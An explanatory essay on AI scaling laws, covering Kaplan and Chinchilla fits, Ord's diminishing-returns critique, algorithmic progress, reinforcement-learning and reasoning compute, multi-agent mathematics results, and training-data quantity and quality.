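Merali could not separate the effect of more training text from that of larger models. Researchers can separate the two effects on the loss, the average error of a model's next-token predictions, because they choose each model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. The scaling laws come from such experiments.

### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

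In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many models and fitted three formulas to the results:

L = (N_c / N)^0.076

L = (D_c / D)^0.095

L = (C_c / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and C is the training compute. N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants. Each formula applies only when the other inputs aren't limiting the model's performance, so the data formula assumes a model large enough to learn from all the text.

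These are *power laws*, which means that each doubling of a given input multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.050, or 0.966, a fall of 3.4%. Doubling the data lowers the loss by 6.4%, and doubling the parameters lowers it by 5.1%. A model with a loss of 3 would reach 2.90 after one doubling of compute and 2.80 after two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the returns as a few per cent for each doubling of model or data.

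Kaplan's formulas have no minimum. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula that has one. They had trained more than 400 models, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recount in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a study that re-examined the results. The formula is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the floor, the second is the error that remains because the model is too small, and the third is the error that remains because it was trained on too little text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* compares the model's size to a telescope's aperture and the amount of text to the exposure time. A wider aperture or a longer exposure reveals finer detail, but neither can completely replace the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that when a model is too small for its text, more text mostly repeats patterns that the model can't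 fully represent.

Hoffmann and colleagues named their model Chinchilla, and people use the same name for the law. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula estimates its loss at 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. It also estimates that doubling the training text alone would have reduced the last term from 0.163 to 0.134 and the loss to 1.91, which is a 1.5% fall in the loss, or a 12% fall in the reducible loss. More text would not reduce the 0.08 term, which comes from the model's size.

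### Why the two laws disagree

Weng (2026) writes in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that scaling laws are at their core about how to divide a compute budget between parameters and text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that, for compute C, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3 followed this pattern, with 175 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that both should grow as C^0.50, or 3.2 times each with ten times the compute, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

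Much of the gap arises because Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, out of their parameter counts. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, simulated the Chinchilla study using small models and leaving out these parameters, and got exponents close to Kaplan's. The omission matters because the table makes up a large share of a small model. If a small model has a table of 26 million parameters and 20 million others, and a large one has a table of 128 million and 2 billion others, the large model is 100 times the size of the small one without the tables but only 46 times with them. Leaving the tables out therefore makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

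In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result on two collections of web text and identified three causes of its disagreement with Chinchilla. Kaplan's count left out the computation in the model's last layer. The warm-up, an opening phase of training in which the program gradually makes larger adjustments to the model, was the wrong length. And the best settings for the training program change with the size of the model. After they corrected all three, their results closely matched Chinchilla's.

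So Chinchilla's advice on dividing compute has held up well, but its fitted formula is less secure. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best division in three ways, and the formula came from the third. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, shows how to calculate the division from the formula. If the exponents for parameters and data are α and β, the best number of parameters grows as C^(β/(α+β)), where C is compute. With the fitted values of 0.34 and 0.28, parameters grow as C^0.45 and text as C^0.55, whereas the other two methods found that both should grow equally.

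Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from the published graphs and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. The margins of error were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required more than 600,000 experiments, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably run fewer than 500. The new fit is

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

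With these exponents, parameters should grow as C^0.51 and text as C^0.49, in line with the other two methods.

The two formulas give Chinchilla almost the same loss, 1.94 and 1.97. But its reducible loss, the part that further scaling could remove, is 0.25 by the first formula and 0.16 by the second, about a third less. The irreducible loss is especially hard to estimate because no model has come close enough to it to show where the curve levels off. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, since its slope can differ under different conditions.

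### A million times the compute

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by Toby Ord, argues that people have misread the scaling laws as good news. Kaplan's graphs show the loss falling in a straight line from corner to corner, but both axes are logarithmic and the horizontal one spans a much larger range. On the compute graph, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute grows a millionfold.

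Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. The compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million. The power is about 11 for data and about 13 for parameters, so doubling accuracy takes roughly 2,000 times the data or 8,000 times the parameters. Ord writes that computer scientists rarely meet powers higher than 3 in such problems, and that they would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew as the 11th, 13th or 20th power.

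Ord also finds diminishing returns in measures other than loss. OpenAI published a graph of its o1 model's accuracy on a hard school mathematics competition, with compute on a logarithmic axis. The points formed roughly a straight line, so equal gains in accuracy required multiplying compute by the same factor each time. Ord describes this kind of exponential growth in compute as characteristic of brute force. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Ord writes that people in any other field would expect to notice an improvement after spending 70 times as much.

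### How the choice of zero changes the answer

Ord's arithmetic is right for the total loss under Kaplan's law, but it measures loss from zero, which no model can reach on real text. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* points out that the early fits implicitly set the lowest possible loss to zero, which biased their exponents.

Ord thinks the Chinchilla results show that each further improvement takes more compute than a power law would imply, because the graph of loss against compute bends away from a straight line. A floor above zero produces this kind of bend. On the original Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute can halve a loss of 3 to 1.5, because the floor is 1.69. The reducible loss, which is the part above the floor, still follows a power law when the developer divides compute well between model size and data. Its exponent is αβ/(α+β), or about 0.154, three times Kaplan's exponent for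 the total loss.

Halving the reducible loss requires halving both the parameter term and the data term. That takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times the parameters and 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times the data. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it takes about 90 times the compute. With the refit exponents, the factors are 7.3 for parameters and 6.7 for data, so it takes about 49 times the compute.

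One can also halve the perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Its reciprocal is the average (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct tokens. At a loss of 3, this average is about 5%, and halving the perplexity doubles it to 10%. To do that, the loss must fall by ln 2, from 3 to 2.31. Under Kaplan's law, this takes (3 / 2.31)²⁰, or about 190, times the compute.

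| What halves | Law | Increase in compute | Doublings of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Kaplan | about 1,000,000 times | 20 |
| Perplexity, from a loss of 3 | Kaplan | about 190 times | 7.6 |
| Reducible loss | Chinchilla, original fit | about 90 times | 6.5 |
| Reducible loss | Chinchilla, refit | about 49 times | 5.6 |

The Kaplan and Chinchilla figures aren't strictly comparable. Kaplan and colleagues used web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while Hoffmann and colleagues used a broader mixture of web pages, books, news and code. The two groups also split their text into tokens differently, so a loss of 3 doesn't mean the same thing in both studies. Even within a single law, the answer depends heavily on which measure is halved. Under the original Chinchilla formula, halving a loss of 3 is impossible. Starting from that loss, halving the perplexity takes about 135 times the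 compute, and halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times.

The figure for perplexity also depends on the starting loss and the unit of text. Under Kaplan's law, halving perplexity takes about 190 times the compute from a loss of 3 per token, but about 5,000 times from a loss of 2. If an average word is four-thirds of a token, a loss of 3 per token is a loss of 4 per word, and halving the perplexity per word takes only about 45 times the compute. The ratio between two losses is the same per word as per token.

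The reducible loss is the natural measure of how much a model has left to learn from the text, although nobody knows exactly where its zero is. Doubling compute does not halve the error on any of these measures. On Kaplan's law, a doubling lowers the total loss by 3.4% and, starting from a loss of 3, the perplexity by about 10%. On the two Chinchilla fits, it lowers the reducible loss by 10% or 12%. Ord's million is an extreme case, but his conclusion that returns diminish holds for every choice of zero.

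### Why the cost might still be worth paying

Ord concedes that scaling has worked and that progress over time has been impressive, even if progress per unit of resources hasn't. When Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, one of Kaplan's co-authors and later the chief executive of Anthropic, saw the scaling laws, a big company could still afford an experiment thousands of times larger than any before it. If that experiment led to a system that could do more than half of all human labour, it would be a good investment however steep the curve.

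How fast compute grows therefore matters as much as the slope of the scaling law. Ord cites an estimate from Epoch AI that training compute was growing fourfold each year. At that rate, halving the reducible loss takes a little over three years on the original Chinchilla fit, and halving the total loss takes ten years on Kaplan's law. Lu points out that scaling laws measure compute in arithmetic operations, but developers pay for chips, electricity and time, so the same reduction in loss costs less whenever hardware improves. Lu concludes that continued scaling depends on repeated doublings of efficiency.

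Ord acknowledges that money and other benefits might also grow much faster than the loss falls. On Kaplan's law, doubling the compute raises accuracy, in Ord's sense, by 3.5%. For a model's value to double with its compute, each 3.5% gain in accuracy would have to double the value, which means value would have to grow as the 20th power of accuracy. This condition is demanding but not absurd, since a slightly better model can sometimes do a job that a slightly worse one can't do at all. A 70-fold increase in compute, the size of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, lowers the loss by only 19% on Kaplan's law, yet Ord agrees that people could easily tell the difference. In the measurements so far, though, practical value has not doubled with compute. In Merali's first experiment, doubling the compute raised translators' earnings per minute by about 5%.

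Ord's essay doesn't take up another possible reply, that the last reductions in loss may matter most. Models learn spelling and common phrases early, because these affect almost every sentence. The remaining loss comes partly from rarer and harder tokens. For example, one token in a 1,000-token passage might be the answer to a sum. If a better model raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 90%, the penalty for that token falls by ln 9, or 2.2 nats. The average loss over the passage then falls by 0.002, which is about 0.1% if the loss was 2. Anyone watching only the average would miss the improvement, even though the model has gone from usually getting the sum wrong to usually getting it right.

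But a model that memorised somebody's telephone number would lower its loss by a similar amount, and hardly anyone would benefit. The average loss doesn't distinguish the two cases, so this reply is weak without evidence about performance on tasks.

Ord also says models might become good enough to improve their own algorithms, in which case expensive scaling might only have to last until then. He still expects appreciable slowing, but in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* he places it from 2027 onwards rather than in 2026, partly because some gains from larger models were still to come.

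### From prediction error to test scores

To learn how lower loss affects performance on tasks, researchers compare models' training compute with their test scores. Training new models is expensive, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used about 100 existing ones in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They found that a few underlying abilities account for most of the differences between models across many tests. Within a family of models, these abilities rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. As ability rises, the score on a given task follows an S-shaped curve, and the researchers could predict several apparently sudden gains from the results of weaker models.

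Capability on the Epoch index of Ho and colleagues also rises in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of compute. Combining their average estimate of this relationship with the S-shaped curve implies that, on a test with a slope of 1, doubling compute raises a score of 50% to about 53%, a score of 10% to 11%, and a score of 90% to 91%. On a test with a slope of 2, a score of 50% rises to about 56%. A test is most sensitive to extra compute near the middle of its range, so a developer who wants to show that scaling still works can choose a test on which current models score about 50%.

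The index can also be used to check how compute affects task length. Ho and colleagues found that METR's time horizon grows approximately as e^(3.69C), where C is a model's capability on their scale, and that this relation explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Doubling the compute adds about 0.12 to C, so it should multiply the horizon by about 1.5, or by 1.4 to 1.7 using their lowest and highest estimates of the effect of compute. The estimate by Whitfill and colleagues implies a factor of 1.37, at the bottom of this range. Both 1.5 and 1.37 are well short of a doubling. However, neither figure comes from an experiment on the horizons of the best current models, and the relation between C and the horizon comes from models that differ in methods as well as compute.

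One proposal from 2026 goes further and treats the logarithm of effective compute as the natural measure of intelligence. It is based on the observation that scores on many AI tests follow a symmetrical S-shaped curve against this logarithm, with scores on a typical test rising from below 10% to above 90% as effective compute grows about tenfold. Some modern IQ tests have questions with a similar curve, where the chance of a correct answer rises from 10% to 90% over roughly 50 IQ points. Matching these two ranges gives about 50 IQ points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, or 15 points for each doubling.

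The figure is a guess, and the proposed range is 25 to 100 points per tenfold increase in effective compute. Direct tests suggest less. On a set of IQ questions kept offline so that models couldn't have read the answers, the best AI scores rose by 15 to 20 points a year, while effective compute grew about tenfold a year. In the proposal, this is a lower bound, because AI systems are much better at some kinds of question than others, which blurs the result of a whole test. Even on the central guess, going from an IQ of 100 to one of 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases. The proposal also includes a warning against dividing one IQ by another, so it supports the claim that doubling effective compute adds 15 points, but not that any amount of compute doubles intelligence.

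Critics objected that the curves get their shape from how people design tests. Nobody releases a test that the best models already pass, and designers mix easy and hard questions so that it stays useful for a while. Scores would therefore follow a similar curve however fast AI was improving. The defence was that a logarithmic scale gives the simplest description, because only on that scale are the curves symmetrical and about equally wide. Convenience is a respectable reason to choose a scale, but the intervals on a convenient scale may not match anything that people mean by intelligence.

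Another objection was based on pairs of large and small models from the same developer. From their sizes, the proposal would predict that the small models are 30 or more IQ points less intelligent, but the gap didn't seem that large. The reply was that developers train the small models on the output of the large ones, which makes them better than their size suggests. That may be correct, but if so, such pairs can't test the proposal.

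A third critic pointed out that the loss follows a power law, not a logarithm. The two are compatible, because if the reducible loss is proportional to C^−0.154, where C is compute, then minus its natural logarithm rises by about 0.11 with every doubling of compute. We can't tell from the data whether the reducible loss or minus its logarithm is the better measure of ability, just as we couldn't for the Epoch index and its exponential.

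### How much of the progress comes from better algorithms

Developers can also lower the loss by finding methods that need less compute for the same result. Ord cites an older estimate from Epoch AI that better algorithms cut the required compute to about a third each year. If the compute used also grows fourfold a year, effective compute would grow about twelvefold. Ord credits about 40% of that gain to algorithms.

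Ho and colleagues looked at how much the leading models' scores on the index had risen beyond what their extra compute would explain. Better methods added about 0.3 units of capability a year, just over half of the leading models' total gain. This is equivalent to needing one-sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve are very uncertain. The central estimate is 4, 5 or 20 times a year, depending on which Llama family is used to estimate the effect of compute, and the full range is from 1 (no improvement) to 50. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year, algorithms could account for between none and about 72% of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues distrust the family that gives the highest figure, Llama 3.1, but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they instead tracked the models with the most efficient methods,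 whether or not these were the most capable, the estimate rose to 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. For comparison, Lu cites a study of image recognition in which algorithmic efficiency grew about 1.7 times a year between 2012 and 2019, doubling every 16 months.

Better algorithms don't necessarily change the returns to scale. Ord argues that a method three times as efficient reaches every point on the curve with a third of the compute, without changing the curve's shape. A developer who needed 90 times the compute to halve the reducible loss would still need 90 times as much. This assumes that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues make the same assumption because they lack the data to test it.

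Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers what happens if an algorithm's compute savings depend on the size of the training run. In its example, a new method might halve the compute needed for a small run of 10¹⁵ FLOP but cut it a thousandfold for a large one of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the saving grew steadily between these two sizes, doubling the actual compute would multiply the effective compute by about 2.4. Halving the reducible loss would then take about 35 times the compute instead of 90. Such an algorithm would improve the returns to scale, and the improvement would be hard to predict from small experiments.

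These estimates also count better training data as algorithmic progress, because they include all progress that compute doesn't explain. *The sample efficiency black hole* suggests that data may account for the larger part of this progress, because openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can train on text collected from a rival's public model, but they can't copy its training techniques that way, so such a short lag is easier to explain if most of the advantage is in the data.

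## What more compute buys after pretraining

The scaling laws describe pretraining, but developers have put much of the compute they added since 2024 into other things. Ord notes in *The Scaling Series* that after GPT-4, OpenAI increased its pretraining compute by only another factor of ten, for GPT-4.5, which it then quietly retired. For its reasoning models, starting with o1, it expanded reinforcement learning and let the models write much longer reasoning before answering.

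### Learning from right and wrong answers

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup for mathematics. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem. A program checks each final answer and gives 1 point if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The training program then subtracts the group's average from each score. If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the average is −0.5, so each correct solution gets 1.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5. Training makes the solutions with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

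If all 16 answers to a problem are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. As training goes on, the model masters more problems, and those stop being useful. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped a problem once the model was solving it at least 90% of the time.

Reinforcement learning also gives sparser feedback than pretraining, which corrects the model on every token it predicts. In reinforcement learning, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a verdict of right or wrong, and that verdict carries at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that switching from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the amount a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The information is more relevant, though, because it concerns whether the model solved the problem.

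Expanding reinforcement learning took little extra compute at first because developers were starting from so little. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI processor), which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. From that starting point, a developer could increase reinforcement learning about 29-fold before total training compute doubled. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord guessed in February 2026 that after about one more tenfold increase, reinforcement learning would use as much compute as pretraining. After that, the next doubling of reinforcement learning would raise total training compute by half.

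### A ladder of diminishing returns

Naam arranges the possible relationships between input and output as a ladder. In a proportional relationship, twice the input gives twice the output. Under a power law, output grows as the input raised to an exponent a, so doubling the output takes 2^(1/a) times the input. Under a logarithmic relationship, each doubling of the input adds the same amount of output. On the lowest rung, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the output may approach a ceiling.

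| Returns | Input needed to double the output | Closest published result |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2 times | Copies of a model doing separate routine jobs |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 4 times | Time horizon against training compute (0.454, or 4.6 times) |
| Power law, exponent 0.2 | 32 times | Reducible loss against training compute (0.154, or about 90 times to halve it) |
| Power law, exponent 0.1 | 1,024 times | Experiments per researcher against tokens at OpenAI |
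| Logarithmic | Depends on the starting point | Accuracy of o1 in mathematics against compute |
| Saturating | May be impossible | Accuracy against reinforcement-learning compute, for one model and one set of problems |

When a model's score rises with the logarithm of compute, each doubling of the score takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. Suppose a model scores 20% on a test and gains 20 points from every tenfold increase in compute. Doubling its score to 40% takes 10 times as much compute, and doubling it again to 80% takes 100 times as much as it took to reach 40%.

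OpenAI has published graphs that seem to show its revenue rising in proportion to its compute, with both roughly tripling each year. In the Tremlett and Ord thread, Ord doubts that the compute caused the revenue in that proportion. He thinks it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute the company could afford.

### Longer reasoning, and how charts present it

A model that writes out its reasoning can split a problem into steps, try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. Ten times as much reasoning takes roughly ten times as much compute.

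Ord compared a base model, which has had only pretraining, with the reasoning model developers made from it. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy somewhat even when the reasoning stayed the same length, but it produced a much larger gain by letting the model make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long. He concludes that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer reasoning, and that reinforcement learning scales much worse than either pretraining or inference.

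If he is right, the cost of progress moves from developing a model to using it. A developer trains a model once and can spread the expense over all its users, but longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive.

Ord thinks people misread charts with a logarithmic compute axis, like the ones OpenAI published for o1. Suppose a model scores 20% when it spends $1 per question, 40% at $10, 60% at $100 and 80% at $1,000. On a logarithmic axis, these points form a rising straight line, which looks like steady progress. But going from 20% to 40% costs an extra $9 per question, while going from 60% to 80% costs an extra $900. On an ordinary axis, the line would rise steeply at the left edge and then look almost flat.

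Such a chart can also make a new model look better than it is. If the old model scored 60% at $100 and the new one scores 80% at $1,000, the old one might also have scored 80% at $1,000. A better model would score higher for the same money. Ord found little evidence of that in the charts for o1 and o3.

In the same example, the returns are logarithmic when measured by the percentage of successes, but they can be called moderate when measured by the odds of success. The odds rise from 0.25 to 4 while spending grows a thousandfold. This is close to a power law with an exponent of 0.4, so doubling the odds takes about 5.6 times the money.

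Ord has a similar worry about METR's time horizons, which leave out the cost of running the model. Over the seven years that METR's data cover, Ord writes, models grew about 4,000-fold in parameters and came to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. If the arithmetic per task grew with the product of the two, it rose about 400-million-fold. Task length rose a few thousand-fold, from a few seconds to a few hours. The cost in dollars rose far less than the arithmetic because researchers also made large gains in efficiency.

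### A fitted curve for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how accuracy responds to reinforcement-learning compute. They describe it with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute, R is the share of solutions that are correct, R₀ is that share at the start, and A is the ceiling on R. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

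The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours and tested it on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of the training. The curve fitted to the first half of the run, with a ceiling of 64.5% and a B of 1.70, closely predicted the second half. A power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 100%, although accuracy was levelling off near 65%.

With a B of 1.70, a model halfway to its ceiling in reinforcement learning gets 76% of the way after one doubling of compute, 91% after two and 97% after three. Later in the run, each doubling removes more than two-thirds of the remaining gap. Pretraining approaches its limit more slowly, with each doubling of compute removing only 10% or 12% of the reducible loss. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the reinforcement learning curve is fitted to one model through one run, whereas the pretraining laws compare larger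 and larger models.

Developers can raise the ceiling by changing things other than the amount of compute. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison, and allowing longer answers also raised it. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A lack of new problems may also explain part of the levelling off, because Khatri and colleagues added compute by going through the same problems repeatedly.

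Other runs may be less predictable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict later training with both S-shaped and logarithmic curves. They found that the accuracy of either curve depended on the training problems and the subject of the test.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A model's accuracy could rise because it has learned to solve new kinds of problems, or because it more often uses methods it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued for the second explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They gave models up to k attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct, a measure called pass@k. Models did better after reinforcement learning when they had one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or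 hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts.

For example, suppose the base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Training raises the rate for A to 60% but lowers the rate for B to zero. With one attempt, the average success rate rises from 5.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its average is 96%. The trained model's average is 50%, because it never solves B.

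The base models could have guessed some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning for some of the hardest problems. Of 25 such school-level problems that the base model answered correctly, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. They also calculated that the base models already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that the base model sets the limit for this kind of training, but that a model can exceed that limit by learning from a stronger model's written solutions.

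Several replies report the opposite result. ProRL trained a small model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks and, according to Khatri and colleagues' summary, found solution strategies that the base model lacked. Cheng and colleagues found both patterns. They trained two models on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave them up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. In most cases, training raised success with one attempt but lowered it with 1,024, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, training raised one model's success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

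Cheng and colleagues also classified the strategy used in each solution to 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that was missing from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's solutions compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster search.

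This is weaker evidence of new abilities than it may seem. If the base model uses a strategy in 2% of attempts, it has a 72% chance of not using it in any of 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that training can increase the number of problems a model solves in a fixed number of attempts just by making rare strategies more common.

The dispute depends partly on what counts as already having an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would produce a correct solution. Anyone who claims that the base model can already solve a problem therefore needs to say in how many attempts. Suppose training raises the chance of success on a problem from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Someone limited to 1,000 attempts goes from a 1% chance of a solution to near certainty. For that person, the model has gained an ability, whether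 or not its strategy is new.

Greater reliability also matters on long tasks, where halving the error rate per step doubles the length of the task a model can complete. But the gains may be narrow. Cheng and colleagues found that after the same mathematics training, one of their two models improved on many other subjects while the other got worse. In the Tremlett and Ord thread, Ord says that reinforcement learning works only where a program can verify the answer and developers care enough to train on the task. He thinks test scores have therefore become less representative of what models can do elsewhere.

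### Many agents on one problem

Developers can also spend inference compute on running many copies of a model at once. If each copy works on a separate task, the returns are close to proportional. Naam argues that the gains on a single hard problem often flatten very quickly, and that the clearest evidence from larger teams of agents points to logarithmic returns or worse. He admits that there is less experimental data than he would like. Forecasts of runaway AI progress assume much higher returns. In one model by Davidson and Eth, twice as many AI researchers produce twice as many papers. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

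Gains from adding agents flatten partly because of arithmetic. If each agent works alone and has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one solves it is almost 2% with two agents, 47% with 64, 72% with 128 and 92% with 256. The first doubling nearly doubles the chance of success, but doubling from 256 agents can add only 8 points. Copies of the same model are also likely to try the same approaches, which makes extra copies less useful. Agents that share what they find may do better than this calculation suggests.

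Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the same issue for research in general. A forecast needs to cover both how much research effort is available and how much of it a field can use at once.

The most striking evidence on the other side is a run with about 10,000 agents. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the company's agents had proved that this could happen. The agents finished 88 hours after the first of them started and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million per agent. OpenAI's executives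 put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The run doesn't show how much the number of agents mattered, because OpenAI reported no attempt by a smaller team with the same model and help. The closest comparison is a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents settled that question in about 50 hours, or around 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. But the problems differ in difficulty, and the Navier–Stokes agents had the Euler solution to build on.

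People also steered the work. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents over from other problems, and used OpenAI's Codex software to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The model was also new. OpenAI says it was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and replaced it with a further-trained version during the run. Naam's objection therefore stands. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents, but we can't tell from that number what the later thousands added.

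### What people have verified about the proof

OpenAI released a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. The result covers a fluid under a smooth outside force, a case the official problem statement allows.

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean checks only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. A person still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. But Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. The Lean proof is therefore better supported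 than the paper.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had yet checked it.

### Why a flat curve can still matter

The main reason not to treat these curves as a record of failure is that a problem with a checkable answer needs to be solved only once. Suppose each attempt at a theorem has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and a program can recognise a correct proof. Ten thousand independent attempts then have a 9.5% chance of producing one. If better training raises the chance per attempt to 1 in 10,000, the same number of attempts succeeds 63% of the time. At 1 in 1,000, success is almost certain. Average accuracy would have risen only from 0.001% to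 0.1%, a change that would be hard to see on a graph.

The proof checker is useful even when nobody can follow the proof. In November 2026, five physicists convened by OpenAI confirmed that the company's Lean code proves the first part of another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version.

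The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, because he thinks progress in both comes largely from persistent work on accessible problems. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* contrasts his view with Naam's. It also reports that METR, after studying Anthropic's internal progress, guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration there, though much of the data isn't public. AI research results can be checked, for example by whether the loss is lower, but checking an idea usually means training a model. Testing ten thousand ideas for a better training method would take far more compute than checking ten thousand proofs in Lean.

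The objection is even weaker for open-ended tasks. If 10,000 agents each wrote a report on whether to launch a cheaper pair of headphones, one of the reports might be outstanding, but somebody would have to find it. An AI judge could read them all, but the extra attempts would help only as far as the judge could tell an outstanding report from one that merely looked good.

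## Data quantity and data quality

A developer who doubles pretraining compute and follows the Chinchilla law needs about 1.4 times as much text. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the amount of text needed doubles every year. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that text on the web grows by only about 3% a year, which means it takes 23 years to double. Developers can also keep improving models by choosing better text, using the same text several times, or having models write more of it, which weakens the sceptic's worry about data.

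### What "doubling the data" can mean

The quantity of data is the number of tokens, counted with or without repeats. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts unique data points, so a text used five times in training counts once. Compute depends on all the tokens the model processes, including repeats.

If a developer claims to have doubled a trillion tokens of training data, the second trillion may be new text, a second pass through the old text, near-copies of pages already in the collection, spam that an earlier filter had removed, or text written by another model. The model processes two trillion tokens in every case, but how much more it learns can differ enormously.

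In practice, doubling the data mixes several of these. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens and its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion. The larger collection covered many more languages and included text extracted from PDF files, as well as textbooks, questions and code written by earlier Qwen models.

### Why quality has no single definition

Scaling laws account for the number of tokens but not their quality. Dynomight points out that a model trained on garbage can reach a low loss by predicting garbage well. Researchers generally report that filtering web text helps, but Dynomight found no general theory of how much it helps.

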